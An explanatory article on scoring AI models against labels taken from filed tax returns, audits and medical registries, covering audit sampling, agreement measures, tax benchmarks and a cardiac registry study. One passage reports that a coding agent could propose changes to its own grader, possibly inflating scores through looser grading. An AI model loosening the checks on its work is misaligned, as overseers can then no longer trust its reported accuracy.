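# Using audited professional work as ground truth for evaluating AI

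## What does it mean to take an evaluation's answers from audited work?

An evaluation gives an AI model a set of items and compares each response with a recorded answer, called a label. The labels that the evaluation treats as correct, even if some are wrong, make up its ground truth. Evaluators often pay experts to write labels, but several professions already produce them in their ordinary work. Accountants prepare tax returns, hospital staff fill in disease registries, lawyers sort documents for lawsuits and bookkeepers post entries to ledgers, and in each case other professionals check at least some of the work. An evaluator with access to these records can score a model against them.

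For example, a client who rents out a house sends an accounting firm a folder of emails, spreadsheets and handwritten notes. A preparer reads the folder and enters 212 as the number of "fair rental days" on Schedule E, the part of a US individual return that reports rental income. A reviewer at the firm checks the return, the client signs it and the firm files it. An evaluator can then give a model the same folder and ask for the number of fair rental days. The label, meaning the answer counted as correct, is 212. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a tax-preparation system that its developers scored this way, comparing each field with the filed return. The developers found that some mismatches were not the system's mistakes. The practitioner may have preferred a different treatment, or the tax software may have carried a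 figure forward from the previous year's return. A figure carried forward may not appear in the folder, so a model could read the folder perfectly and still not match the label.

Evaluators put up with such problems because commissioning new tasks from professionals is costly. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, commissioned 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and put each task through about five human reviews. In the 220 tasks released, the work took a professional 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at median wages. Graders then spent over an hour on each comparison of finished products and agreed with one another 71% of the time. *GDPval* calls the process expensive, and it excludes tasks that need personally identifiable information or proprietary software, which rules out most real tax returns and patient charts.

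An archive of audited work contains answers that somebody has already paid for, and its files are as untidy as the clients left them. How far an evaluator can trust the answers depends on who checked them and what the check covered.

### The layers of checking

A preparer's signature on a tax return is a weaker assurance than it might seem. On Form 1040, the US individual return, reproduced in a Drake Software practice set for users of its tax program, the taxpayer declares under penalties of perjury that the return is true, correct and complete to the best of their knowledge. The preparer's declaration is based on "all information of which preparer has any knowledge". Federal rules for tax practitioners, published online in the eCFR, generally let a preparer "rely in good faith without verification" on what the client supplies, but the preparer must ask questions if the information looks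 incorrect, inconsistent or incomplete. So the entry of 212 rental days means that the client's papers supported that number and nothing about them looked odd. The preparer did not undertake to check whether tenants really had the house for 212 days. This matters less for a test than one might expect, because the model also has only the client's papers to work from.

It is less clear what the reviewer must check. The same federal rules require whoever runs a firm's tax practice to take reasonable steps to see that it has adequate procedures, but they do not require a second reading of each return. The duty is more explicit for company audits. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the auditors of US-listed companies and inspects their work. Under its standard *AS 1000*, the partner in charge of an audit must supervise the team and determine that the significant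 judgments behind the audit report have sufficient evidence. Because the partner must make this determination only for significant judgments, a routine entry can get much less of the partner's attention than a disputed estimate.

An auditor is an outsider who checks finished work, usually on a sample. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) fills this role for tax returns, but it examines few of them. Taxgirl (2026), a tax news site, reported that in fiscal 2025 the IRS started about 43,000 examinations of individuals with total positive income above $400,000 and about 264,000 of individuals at or below that level. Americans file well over a hundred million individual returns a year. A filed return is therefore at best reviewed work, and calling an archive of them "audited" overstates how much checking nearly all of them received. Listed companies do get an outside audit every year, but the auditor's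 opinion covers the financial statements "taken as a whole" and "in all material respects", not individual ledger entries.

The last layer is the inspector of auditors, which in the United States is the PCAOB. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors judge whether an audit firm followed the standards in the portions of audits they select. They see the papers the auditor kept and the company's public disclosures, but have no direct access to the company's books or management. They can therefore find that an auditor gathered too little evidence and still be unable to tell whether the accounts are wrong. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers parts of 64 of the firm's audits, 48 of them chosen for risk and 12 at random. Inspectors concluded that the firm had issued its opinion without sufficient evidence in three of the audits, and they listed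 none in which the opinion proved incorrect.

Inspectors' strictness may also change over time. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reported that the share of inspected audits with such unsupported opinions at the four largest firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were at 34% and 33%. Ernst & Young credited its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) doubted that better auditing explains the whole fall. The earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%, and the article put the odds that chance alone produced the latest drop at 1 in 14,000. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one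 of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget.

The author admits that a softer regulator is speculation, and the quoted odds rule out only chance. The PCAOB cautions that it inspects a different mix of audits each year, so a change in selection could lower the rate even if auditors and inspectors worked exactly as before. An evaluator who keeps only the best-checked audits would still have a problem, because a clean inspection in 2025 may not mean what it meant in 2023, and outsiders cannot measure the difference.

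### Sampling, materiality and reasonable assurance

Company auditing has the most exact terms for what a check leaves out. The auditor seeks "reasonable assurance" that the financial statements are free of material misstatement. The PCAOB defines reasonable assurance as a high but not absolute level of assurance.

The word "material" comes from securities law. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* adopts the US Supreme Court's test: a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the total mix of information available. The auditor must express this as a specific amount of money for the financial statements as a whole. The auditor then sets a smaller amount for individual accounts, called the tolerable misstatement, because errors that are minor individually might add up to a material one.

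Auditors then test most accounts by sampling, which the PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines as applying a procedure to less than 100% of the items. They individually examine items large enough to matter on their own. They sample the rest because, the PCAOB reasons, examining everything is seldom worth the cost and time. In its example, an auditor picks every twentieth item from a population of 1,000, finds overstatements of $3,000 in the sample of 50, and multiplies by 20 to project a total overstatement of $60,000. The auditor can accept the account if the projected total is well below the tolerable misstatement. In a second example, a projected misstatement of $10,000 in a $1 million balance gives reasonable comfort because the tolerable amount is $50,000. Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) likewise says the purpose of a sample is to draw a conclusion about the population it came from. In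 the first example, 950 of the 1,000 items go into the archive without the auditor having tested them this way.

Auditors measure materiality in dollars, but an evaluation counts items, so the same dollar amount of misstatement can produce very different label error rates (the share of labels that are wrong). Suppose that the $1 million balance consists of 1,000 entries and contains $10,000 of misstatements. If ten entries are each wrong by $1,000, the label error rate is 1%. If 200 entries are each wrong by $50, the rate is 20%, and a score computed from those labels would be badly distorted.

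Even checking every item would leave errors. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk. An auditor may examine a misstated document and fail to recognize the problem, or may choose a procedure that could never reveal it. For instance, asking customers to confirm the debts on a company's books will not turn up debts that nobody recorded. Labels from a ledger omit unrecorded items too, so a model that correctly spots a missing invoice would lose marks because the ledger has no matching entry. Auditors also misjudge how much to sample. In one of the three deficient Deloitte audits, inspectors found that the firm had tested too few revenue items at one business unit.

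### Archive, double-review and synthetic labels

Descriptions of AI benchmarks often run together three sources of labels that deserve different degrees of trust.

Archive labels are the answers that professionals recorded at the time, used unchanged. One example is the 212 rental days on the filed return. Somebody relied on that answer, and an error could have cost the client money, so the preparer had a reason to be careful that a paid annotator lacks. But the archive keeps every entry as recorded, including ones that reflect the firm's habits or that software carried over.

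To create double-review labels, researchers start from the same real records but have two people independently answer the questions again. If their answers differ, adjudication, often by a third person, produces a single label. Medical registries check their own quality in a similar way. One abstractor reads a patient's record to answer the registry's fixed list of questions (abstraction), and a second repeats the work without relying on the first (re-abstraction). Fresh review lets the evaluator measure how often competent people disagree, which isn't possible with a single filed answer, but it also requires the expert hours that using the archive was supposed to save.

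Synthetic labels are the answers to invented cases that imitate the workflow. An IRS (2025) test scenario for the 2025 Form 1040 describes a made-up taxpayer with two child care providers, $980 of education expenses and $1,475 of moving expenses. Drake Software's practice return concerns a taxpayer in Atlanta surnamed Pine, who has a son called Spruce. Whoever invents the facts can work out the answer under the rules, and can publish everything because no real person's affairs are involved. But a synthetic case contains only the difficulties its author thought of, so it won't include a contradictory email or a half-legible note unless someone adds one.

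Most published benchmarks in these fields use double-review or synthetic labels, in large part because tax files, patient charts and company ledgers are confidential and belong to people who did not agree to release them. A high score on invented tax returns is evidence that a model can apply tax rules and do arithmetic, but it is weaker evidence that the model can handle a real client's files.

### Measures of agreement

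When two people answer the same items, the choice of how to measure their agreement matters a great deal. Lawyers ran into this early. Grossman and Cormack (2013) compiled *The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology Assisted Review* because the profession was giving one term several meanings and using several terms for the same thing.

Suppose two lawyers, A and B, independently read the same 1,000 documents and mark those that are responsive, meaning covered by the other side's request in a lawsuit. Each marks 50, with 25 in common.

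| | B marks | B does not mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| A does not mark | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Raw inter-rater agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. A and B agree that 25 documents are responsive and 925 are not, so their agreement is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. If an evaluator takes A's marks as ground truth and scores B against them, the same 95% is called accuracy.

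Recall is the share of true positives that B found. A marked 50 documents and B caught 25 of them, so recall is 50%. Precision is the share of B's reported positives that are true. B also marked 50 documents, and 25 of those are true positives, so precision is 50% too. The two figures are equal only because A and B marked the same number of documents. If B had marked 100 and caught 40 of A's 50, recall would be 80% and precision 40%.

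Overlap, also called the Jaccard index, measures agreement without using either lawyer as the authority. It is the number of documents both lawyers marked divided by the number at least one marked, which here is 25 out of 75, or 33%.

Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for the agreement one would expect by chance. Each lawyer marks 5% of the documents. If they marked at random at that rate, both would mark a given document with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and both would pass over it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Expected agreement is the sum, 0.905. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

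κ = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be no better than chance.

The 95% is so high because neither lawyer wanted 925 of the documents. A third lawyer who marked nothing would also agree with A on 95% of documents, but with a recall and kappa of zero. The *Glossary* from Nuix, a vendor of document-review software, also warns that accuracy can be high even when the software has found few of the truly positive documents.

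Raw agreement also doesn't show how common positives are. Suppose A and B each mark 500 of the 1,000 documents, with 475 marked by both. They still disagree on 50 documents, so raw agreement remains 95%, but overlap is now 90% and kappa is 0.90. An agreement rate from a field where positives are rare cannot be compared with one from a field where they are common unless both are reported with the share of positives.

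## Can filed tax returns serve as ground truth?

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) divides tax filing into three tasks. The first is collecting documents, such as the W-2 form on which an employer states a worker's wages. The second is preparing the inputs, which means working out what each document shows and entering it in tax software. The third is calculating the return, which the software does. A filed return contains the results of all three tasks, but its figures make better labels for some tasks than for others.

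In the rented house example, the 212 rental days are an input that the preparer took from the client's papers, while the tax due is calculated. If the client forgot to send a lease, both figures could be wrong even though the preparer and the software made no mistake.

### Calculation and judgment

Tax calculation follows published instructions, so nearly every set of inputs has one correct result, though it may differ from what the tax rates alone would give. *TaxCalcBench* includes a head of household (roughly, an unmarried person who supports a dependant) with a taxable income of $26,000 in 2024. The tax rates are 10% on the first $16,550 and 12% on the remaining $9,450, which comes to $2,789. Claude Opus 4 gave that answer and was marked wrong, because IRS instructions require anyone with a taxable income below $100,000 to look up the tax in a table. The table has a single entry of $2,792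 for incomes from $26,000 to $26,050, which is the tax on $26,025, the middle of the band.

Independent tax calculators can agree closely. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) compared a hand-coded version of the 2018 income tax with TAXSIM, a calculator from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The two came within $1 of each other on all 200 synthetic returns. Bock and colleagues note that the rounding rules occasionally allow more than one answer, so some differences of that size are legitimate.

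The IRS has no answer key to share with evaluators. According to Bock and colleagues, it doesn't maintain a tax engine, the program that turns inputs into a finished return. Software companies have to write their own from instructions in English, and they have built only about a dozen. The IRS came closest to having one with Direct File, its own filing system, which *Law And Order* (2026) reports took more than two years and $16 million to build. The IRS has since ended the service, and the tax writer Barbara Weltman notes that taxpayers could not use it for their 2025 returns.

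A tax return often has no single right answer. Hemel, Holtzblatt and Rosenthal (2022), in *The Tax Gap's Many Shades of Gray*, give the example of a taxpayer who buys dinner for a client who is also a friend. They discuss both business and personal matters, so it is unclear whether the taxpayer can deduct the meal. The IRS uses 20 factors to decide whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor, and the importance of each factor varies with the occupation. The value of shares in a private company is largely a matter of opinion.

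Tax lawyers deal with this by estimating probabilities. Many use "substantial authority" for a position with about a 40% chance of prevailing and "should" for one with at least a 60% chance. A client can therefore file a return based on a position that their own lawyer would expect to lose in a dispute. The return shows only the resulting number. An evaluator who uses that number as the label will mark a model wrong for choosing the other treatment, even if that treatment was stronger.

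Preparers also have to notice when the facts don't fit together, and current models are much worse at this than at calculation. *Solving Versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) gave six models 91 short tax cases, and four of the models came within 10% of the correct tax on 89% to 97% of them. It then added contradictions to the cases, such as saying that a couple files both jointly and separately. The same four models returned the original answer 63% to 76% of the time without mentioning a problem. When asked to check the facts instead of computing the tax, they flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. A human preparer would have called the client, and the filed return would reflect the client's answer.

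### A system scored against filed returns

Srinivasan and colleagues describe a tax-preparation system that makes the most direct use of filed returns as labels. Engineers from Thrive Holdings and OpenAI built it for Crete, a network of more than 30 accounting firms, and it processed 7,000 returns in the 2026 filing season. A practitioner uploads the client's files and any notes. The system extracts values from them, records the source of each one, and enters the values in the firm's tax software as a draft. The practitioner corrects the draft and files the return. Since the tax software does most of the arithmetic, comparing the draft with the filed return mainly tests preparation.

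The developers counted the returns on which at least 75%, 90% or 100% of the draft's fields matched the filed return. At launch, a quarter of returns reached the 75% mark. Within six weeks, 86% did, and the developers say the share at the two higher marks grew even faster. Meanwhile, the work became harder as the system moved from wage statements and similar forms to rental schedules and K-1s, which report each partner's share of a partnership's income. The developers also report accuracy of up to 97% and say the system saved practitioners about a third of their preparation time. However, a return can reach the 75% mark with a quarter of its fields wrong, so the 86% figure reflects how much correction the drafts still needed rather than how many were fit to file.

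Some mismatches between the draft and the filed return occurred because the system misread or missed something in the client's files. In other cases, it read the value correctly but sent it to the wrong place in the tax software, or the product didn't yet support the form. Other mismatches had causes outside the system. Besides practitioners' preferences and carried-forward figures, the developers list tax judgments and values that someone added or changed elsewhere in the filing process.

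Practitioners helped the developers tell these cases apart. The developers then grouped similar mismatches to look for patterns. If the system kept missing the number of fair rental days and practitioners kept filling it in, the developers turned those returns into a test set. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used the test set to find the cause and propose a fix, which engineers reviewed. The system took about six weeks and a lot of engineering oversight to reach 90% precision and recall on rental properties.

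Codex could also propose changes to the grader if it was counting ordinary noise as failure. That is reasonable, because a grader that penalizes the system for figures carried forward from last year is measuring the wrong thing. But some of the rise from a quarter to 86% could have come from looser grading, and the developers do not say how much.

A more serious problem is that the labels were not independent of the system, because each return began as the system's own draft. If a practitioner missed a wrong figure in the draft, the firm filed it and the comparison counted it as correct. The published scores may therefore be higher than the system would get against returns people prepared from scratch. Returns filed before a firm adopted any such system avoid this problem. Rivet's *TaxBench*, another vendor's test, also draws on real client questions and documents, but more than 40 accountants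 validated the outputs.

### Labels built from rules

The two main public benchmarks for individual returns use no filed returns. The older one, *TaxCalcBench* (July 2025), covers only calculation. Column Tax, a tax software company, tests its own engine on cases its analysts write by hand. Bock and colleagues took 51 of these, all fairly simple federal returns for 2024, and gave each model every input it needed.

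The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every scored line right on 32% of the returns. Allowing an error of up to $5 per line raised this to 52%, largely because models kept computing the tax from the rates instead of looking it up in the tax table. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 81% of individual lines right. A single early mistake can make the lines below it wrong. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, subtracted a $1,212 early-withdrawal penalty from $1,222 of interest and reported $10, when the penalty belonged on a different schedule. All of these models are now well behind the best available.

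*TaxLab* (Columbia DAPLab, 2026) also tests part of tax preparation. Its developers wrote 3,142 rules covering 63 tax issues. Each rule fills in one field on a form, lists the facts and other fields it depends on, and cites an official source. A certified public accountant (CPA) checked every rule against its source. A CPA also designed 10 examples, and a language model generated taxpayer facts that would trigger a wide range of rules. The developers ran the rules on each of the resulting 55 cases to get the correct return, and a CPA reviewed them all.

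A model taking the test receives some of the taxpayer's facts, a collection of IRS guidance and a blank return, which it has 30 minutes to complete. It has to get the remaining facts by questioning a simulated taxpayer, who answers only what it asks. A model that doesn't detect that a fact is missing will either get a field wrong or invent a fact.

*TaxLab* reports three scores. Two of them use "anchor fields", the fields that a CPA picked out for checking.

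| Score | What has to match the correct return | Best result among nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Final Return Accuracy | The final outcome on Form 1040 | 81.8% of returns (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Compliance Field Accuracy | Each anchor field, counted separately | 91.9% of fields (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Perfect Filing Accuracy | Every anchor field on the return | 64.0% of returns (Claude Opus 5.5) |

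With only 55 cases, each return counts for almost two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The rules make it possible to trace errors. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 made mistakes on the deduction for medical and dental expenses at 5.2 times its average rate. Access to the IRS documents raised GPT-6 Astra's share of perfect returns by 7.3 percentage points.

Both teams had good reasons to work from rules. They could invent taxpayers and so avoid the law on tax confidentiality, and their labels don't repeat a preparer's omissions or a client's preferences. Rules also give better control over coverage. An archive has many wage earners and few people with unusual deductions, whereas *TaxLab* covers all 63 issues, and a typical pair of its cases shares only about a fifth of its issues or rules. But the rules have to be able to decide every case, so the dinner with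 a client who is also a friend would need a fact that settles whether it was business.

Rules can also contain bugs. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined a program behind one tax benchmark's labels. The program's clauses for the middle tax brackets checked that income was below the bracket's upper limit, but not that it was above the lower limit. For a married couple with a taxable income of $42,876, the program could therefore derive two other amounts of tax besides the correct $7,208. The benchmark's stored label was correct, so checking it would not have revealed the bug.

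For questions that rules can't decide, evaluators can pay professionals to write the answers. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (September 2026) has 193 research questions, mostly on US corporate tax, and scores each response against tax experts' list of required points. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 77.64%, but it satisfied every point on only 49.22% of the questions. The best score on numbers and calculations was 87.97%, compared with 73.18% on forms and filings, which fits the view that calculation is the easier part of the work.

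### How accurate are filed returns?

In early 2014, undercover investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, visited 19 offices of commercial tax preparers, posing as a waitress or a mechanic. McTigue (2014), in *Paid Tax Return Preparers*, reported that only two of the 19 preparers calculated the correct refund. The waitress was due $3,804, and the ten preparers who saw her calculated refunds from $3,752 to $7,522. GAO had worked out the correct returns with help from tax experts, including Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, and had coached its investigators to answer questions consistently, so the preparers had little room for legitimate disagreement.

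Many of the preparers made the same mistakes. Four left out the waitress's cash tips, which made her refund $654 too high. Three others left out the tips and also claimed a tax credit for a child who did not live with her, which made the refund $3,718 too high. Two preparers showed the mechanic what his refund would be with and without his side income, and then left the income out. Shared mistakes like these are especially bad for an evaluation because a model that makes them too would score well. If the ten returns prepared for the waitress supplied the labels, a model that reported her tips in full would disagree with nine of them on total income.

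The visits also produced correct entries for incorrect reasons. The mechanic was ineligible for the credit for child-care expenses because he and his wife had paid for the care so that they could run errands, and the credit covers only care that lets parents work or look for work. All 19 preparers correctly left the credit off, but several told him that the obstacle was the child-care provider's missing Social Security number. An evaluator with only the filed returns would count all 19 entries as good labels and couldn't detect the faulty reasoning.

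GAO warned that 19 visits cannot represent the industry. It also left out CPA firms, so the results are weak evidence about accounting firms like Crete's. But the kind of preparer it tested is common. GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026) found that paid preparers file for more than half of all taxpayers and that most of these preparers face no testing or education requirements.

The IRS has broader evidence from its National Research Program, which audits a random sample of individual returns, with some groups sampled more heavily. McTigue reported that for 2006 to 2009, an estimated 60% of returns by paid preparers contained an error that changed the tax or refund, compared with 50% of returns that taxpayers prepared themselves. Preparers get the more complicated returns and depend on what their clients tell them, so the difference doesn't show that they do worse work. A return counts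 toward the 60% even if only one entry is wrong, so the share of wrong labels from such returns could be lower.

Errors are far more common in some fields of a tax return than in others. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) gives IRS estimates that taxpayers misreport about 1% of income when a third party, such as an employer, also reports most of it to the IRS, and about 55% when there is little or no such reporting. An estimated 28% of people with income from their own unincorporated business reported it correctly. About 65% reported too little, by an average of $13,500, and 7.5% reported too much. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tax Gap* also puts rents in the poorly reported group. Wages from a filed return should therefore make reliable labels, but rental income needs more caution.

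These estimates compare returns with the taxpayer's real finances rather than with the client's papers, so they count a plumber's omitted cash income as an error even if the accountant never heard of it. The waitress's return is different because she told the preparers about her tips. An evaluator needs to know how often preparers mishandle information they have, but the error rates from random audits also include errors caused by what clients forgot or hid.

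### What examiners miss

An evaluator could use only returns that the IRS has examined, with the examiners' figures as labels. Examiners can look beyond the papers the client gave the preparer. But the IRS thinks they still miss a great deal, and it corrects for this using detection-controlled estimation.

The method compares examiners who audited similar returns. In an example from Hemel and colleagues, Daniel finds an average of $1,000 of unreported business income per return, Janet finds $5,000 and Steve finds $10,000. The method treats Steve as the best examiner and assumes that the others would have found as much if they had been equally good. If Steve finds everything, the IRS multiplies Daniel's findings by 10 and Janet's by 2. In practice, the IRS makes the comparison statistically for each type of income, and generally needs each examiner to have done at least 15 audits involving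 that type.

According to GAO, the correction raised the estimate of tax lost to underreporting by individuals in 2014 to 2016 from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. For people with their own unincorporated businesses, it raised the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion. If the method is right, examiners missed nearly half of all individual underreporting in audits meant to measure it.

Hemel and colleagues doubt that the examiner who finds the most unreported income is always the best. That examiner might be more aggressive, and the method would then multiply the examiner's mistakes across everyone else's audits. The estimates also use the examiner's recommendation before any appeal. Hemel and colleagues point out that in ordinary audits closed in fiscal years 2015 to 2019, the IRS assessed only 63% of the additional tax that examiners recommended. Some of the other 37% was probably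 owed, because IRS appeals officers can give up tax to avoid the cost and risk of going to court. The method could also make the estimates too low, since it can't detect income that every examiner misses. IRS officials told GAO that they don't know whether the result is too high or too low.

Detection-controlled estimation adjusts national totals, so even a perfect correction would not show an evaluator which return is wrong or which line to change. A second audit of the same return could show this, as well as how often examiners agree, but IRS officials told GAO that they cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. The nearest substitute is a pilot in which two groups of examiners independently reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million for possible problems. One group specialized in very wealthy taxpayers, and the other normally did the random audits. The two groups generally identified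 different issues.

Returns from high earners are especially unreliable as ground truth. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* found that the random audits of 2006 to 2013 missed most of the sophisticated evasion through offshore intermediaries and pass-through businesses, such as partnerships, whose owners report the profits on their own returns. This was partly because of how the audits were sampled. Hemel and colleagues explain that the IRS sampled individual returns but not partnerships' returns, so an examiner might check that a partner had copied a figure correctly without checking where it came from. The offshore findings may be out of date, because the United States has since pressed foreign banks to report their American customers. For partnership income, an examiner's acceptance of a wealthy person's return is still weak evidence that the return is right.

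Examined returns are also becoming scarcer. GAO reports that the random-audit program covered about 14,200 returns for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021, when the IRS was also using AI models to choose them. More recently, ordinary audits have fallen too. CFO Brew reports that new audits of individuals dropped by 30% between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) reported a 76% fall in audits of partnerships between 2023 and 2025. An evaluator who wants labels from examined returns for recent partnership income will find very few.

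## How reliable are the answers in medical registries?

Medical registries can check how often two people reading the same patient's chart record the same answers, because the chart stays on file. They have done this for decades, and researchers often publish the results for each question separately. There is little such evidence for tax audits, because examiners rarely audit the same return twice.

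A registry collects the same facts about every patient with a particular disease or procedure. The American College of Cardiology runs several, including CathPCI, which covers procedures to examine or reopen the heart's arteries at more than 1,600 US hospitals. CathPCI's fixed questions range from the patient's date of birth to the reason for the procedure. The college has a certification program for abstractors, the people who fill in the answers from medical records. For many questions, they must choose from a list of answers.

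A coding manual tells abstractors what to enter when the chart allows more than one answer. For instance, Scotland's cancer registry used to record the date treatment "commenced". Brewster, Crichton and Muir (1994) explain in *How accurate are Scottish cancer registration data?* that the rules defined this as the date of first admission for patients who had stayed in hospital, and the date of the first consultation for those who had only attended clinics. Even patients who were never treated had such a date. By contrast, Palmér, Blomqvist and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of primary and outcome data quality*, dated breast cancers in central Sweden from the first diagnostic biopsy. The same patient can therefore have different correct dates under different rules, and a model that hasn't seen the manual has to guess which to give.

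Registries check abstractors' work in two main ways. In double abstraction, two people abstract the same chart, and if their answers differ, they may discuss the case or pass it to someone else. Flatiron Health, a company that compiles research data from cancer patients' records, sends such cases to an in-house panel, according to *Real-world study of overall survival with palbociclib plus aromatase inhibitor*. In outside re-abstraction, people who don't work for the registry reread a sample of charts, sometimes many years later. Palmér and colleagues used an oncology resident and a nurse, who didn't know whether the registry had recorded that each woman's cancer had returned. These samples are usually small. The Scottish researchers drew 6.9% of one year's registrations, so most entries in that archive were never checked by a second reader.

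### A model on two cardiac registries

In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models could do an abstractor's job at two medical centers. In a pilot at the first center, they asked the model to find every source in the record that might answer each of 168 questions about three patients who had received heart devices. Questions about medical history and risk factors had an average of 89 candidate sources, and the model could get an answer from only 42% of them. Abstractors used these results to decide which documents the model would see for each group of questions in the main test.

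The main test took place at the second center, which used a different record system. It covered 232 CathPCI questions and 25 patients. Not every question applied to every patient, so there were 4,214 answers. Two certified abstractors answered each question independently. They agreed about 98% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The model then received the registry's definition of the question, any list of permitted answers and the chosen documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled the more complex questions and Claude Haiku 3.5 the simpler ones.

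The models matched the abstractors' consensus exactly on 87% of answers. Another 2% were partial matches, where the response contained the correct value. The models were wrong on 9% and declined to answer about 1%. Accuracy is 89.6% if partial matches count as correct and declined questions are left out.

Before the test, the abstractors sorted the questions into six categories by how much clinical reasoning each required. The table gives the models' average accuracy on the 157 questions that had at least 20 answers.

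| Category | Example | Questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication or event flag | Whether the patient went home with a certain drug | 62 | 96.1% |
| Yes-or-no clinical condition | Diabetes | 41 | 94.9% |
| Administrative | Date of birth | 18 | 93.7% |
| Laboratory or physical measurement | Hemoglobin | 10 | 90.1% |
| Clinical interpretation | Reason for the visit to the catheterization lab | 22 | 76.6% |
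| Event timing | Time of arrival | 4 | 62.0% |

The large gap between the first four categories and the last two fits earlier work. Matheson and colleagues cite a study in which models read the function of the heart's main pumping chamber almost perfectly from angiography reports, but did much worse at identifying the artery that had caused the problem.

The further drop from 76.6% to 62.0% is much less certain. The timing category has only four questions, on which the models scored 20%, 60%, 80% and 88%. The 20% was for the patient's arrival time, which the ambulance crew, the triage nurse and the admitting nurse may each have recorded differently. Without that question, the average would be 76%. The models also had to read the entire chart for three of the four timing questions but only selected documents for the others, so they may have struggled with the amount of text as well as the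 conflicts in it.

The stronger of the two models got the more complex questions, so the results probably fall less steeply across the categories than they would have if one model had answered everything. Anthropic has since released much stronger models than either, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, though the order of the categories may hold for longer.

Matheson and Castillo work for Carta Healthcare, which conducted the study and whose abstractors wrote the labels. The other two authors advise the company. A finding that models are much less accurate than human abstractors is convenient for a company that employs abstractors. However, the researchers published the accuracy on each of the 157 questions, so readers can see where the models failed.

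### Averages that hide the hard questions

The 89.6% figure weights every answer equally, so a question that applied to all 25 patients counts 25 times as much as a question that applied to one. Averaging the accuracies of the 232 questions instead gives 84.0%. For example, suppose the model answers one question correctly for 24 of 25 patients and another for three of five. It has answered 27 of 30 correctly, or 90%, but its average across the two questions is 78%.

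In the cardiac study, the 157 questions with at least 20 answers had an average accuracy of 91.5%. The average across all 232 questions was 84.0%, so the other 75 must have averaged about 68%. Those 75 supplied only about a tenth of the answers, so they barely affect the weighted average of 89.6%. The weighted average is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how many corrections a batch of charts will need. For someone worried about unusual patients, the 84.0% is more useful, and the accuracy on each question is better still, although a question with only five answers gives a very rough estimate.

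The abstractors' 98% agreement is also an average over all the answers, and Matheson and colleagues did not record how it varied by category. Two percent of 4,214 answers is about 84 disagreements. If these were spread evenly, the abstractors would have agreed 98% of the time even on the six questions where the models did worst. If all 84 fell on those six questions, which account for only 150 answers, the abstractors would have agreed on just 44% of them. Neither case is likely, but both are consistent with the published 98%.

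Matheson and colleagues argue that the hard questions mostly have right answers, which a careful reader can reach by reconciling several documents. If the models' 12% and 20% accuracy on the two worst questions reflected uncertainty about the truth, they reason, the abstractors would have disagreed nearly as often. But the models missed only 42 answers on those two questions, and 84 disagreements between abstractors would be more than enough to account for all of them. The researchers concede that the many easy questions raise the 98% agreement rate. They also defined clinical interpretation as the category in which trained abstractors could reasonably disagree, so agreement there was probably lower than on patients' sex.

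### Scoring a person alongside the model

Comparing the models' 89.6% with the abstractors' 98% isn't quite fair, because the consensus consists of the abstractors' own answers. Wherever the two abstractors agreed, both were automatically scored as correct. A better test would score a person and a model against answers from someone else.

*Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes VALID, a procedure that Flatiron, an affiliate of the drug company Roche, uses to check data that a model extracts from health records. VALID compares the model with expert abstractors on each variable, such as the date of diagnosis. It also uses automated checks to find implausible or contradictory records. Cohen (2025) says in *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* that these checks are necessary because a date that is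 wrong by a few days can put events out of order. Finally, researchers repeat an analysis, such as an estimate of survival, to see whether the model's data give the same result as data from human abstractors.

For the comparison by variable, two abstractors read each chart independently. One abstractor's answers become the reference, and Flatiron scores both the model and the other abstractor against them. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

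F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. For example, a precision of 90% and a recall of 50% give an F1 of 64%.

If the model's F1 is 80% and the other abstractor scores 82%, the model departs from the reference only slightly more than a trained person does. If the other abstractor scores 98%, the model has a real weakness. The comparison shows whether replacing an abstractor with the model would change the data more than replacing them with a colleague would.

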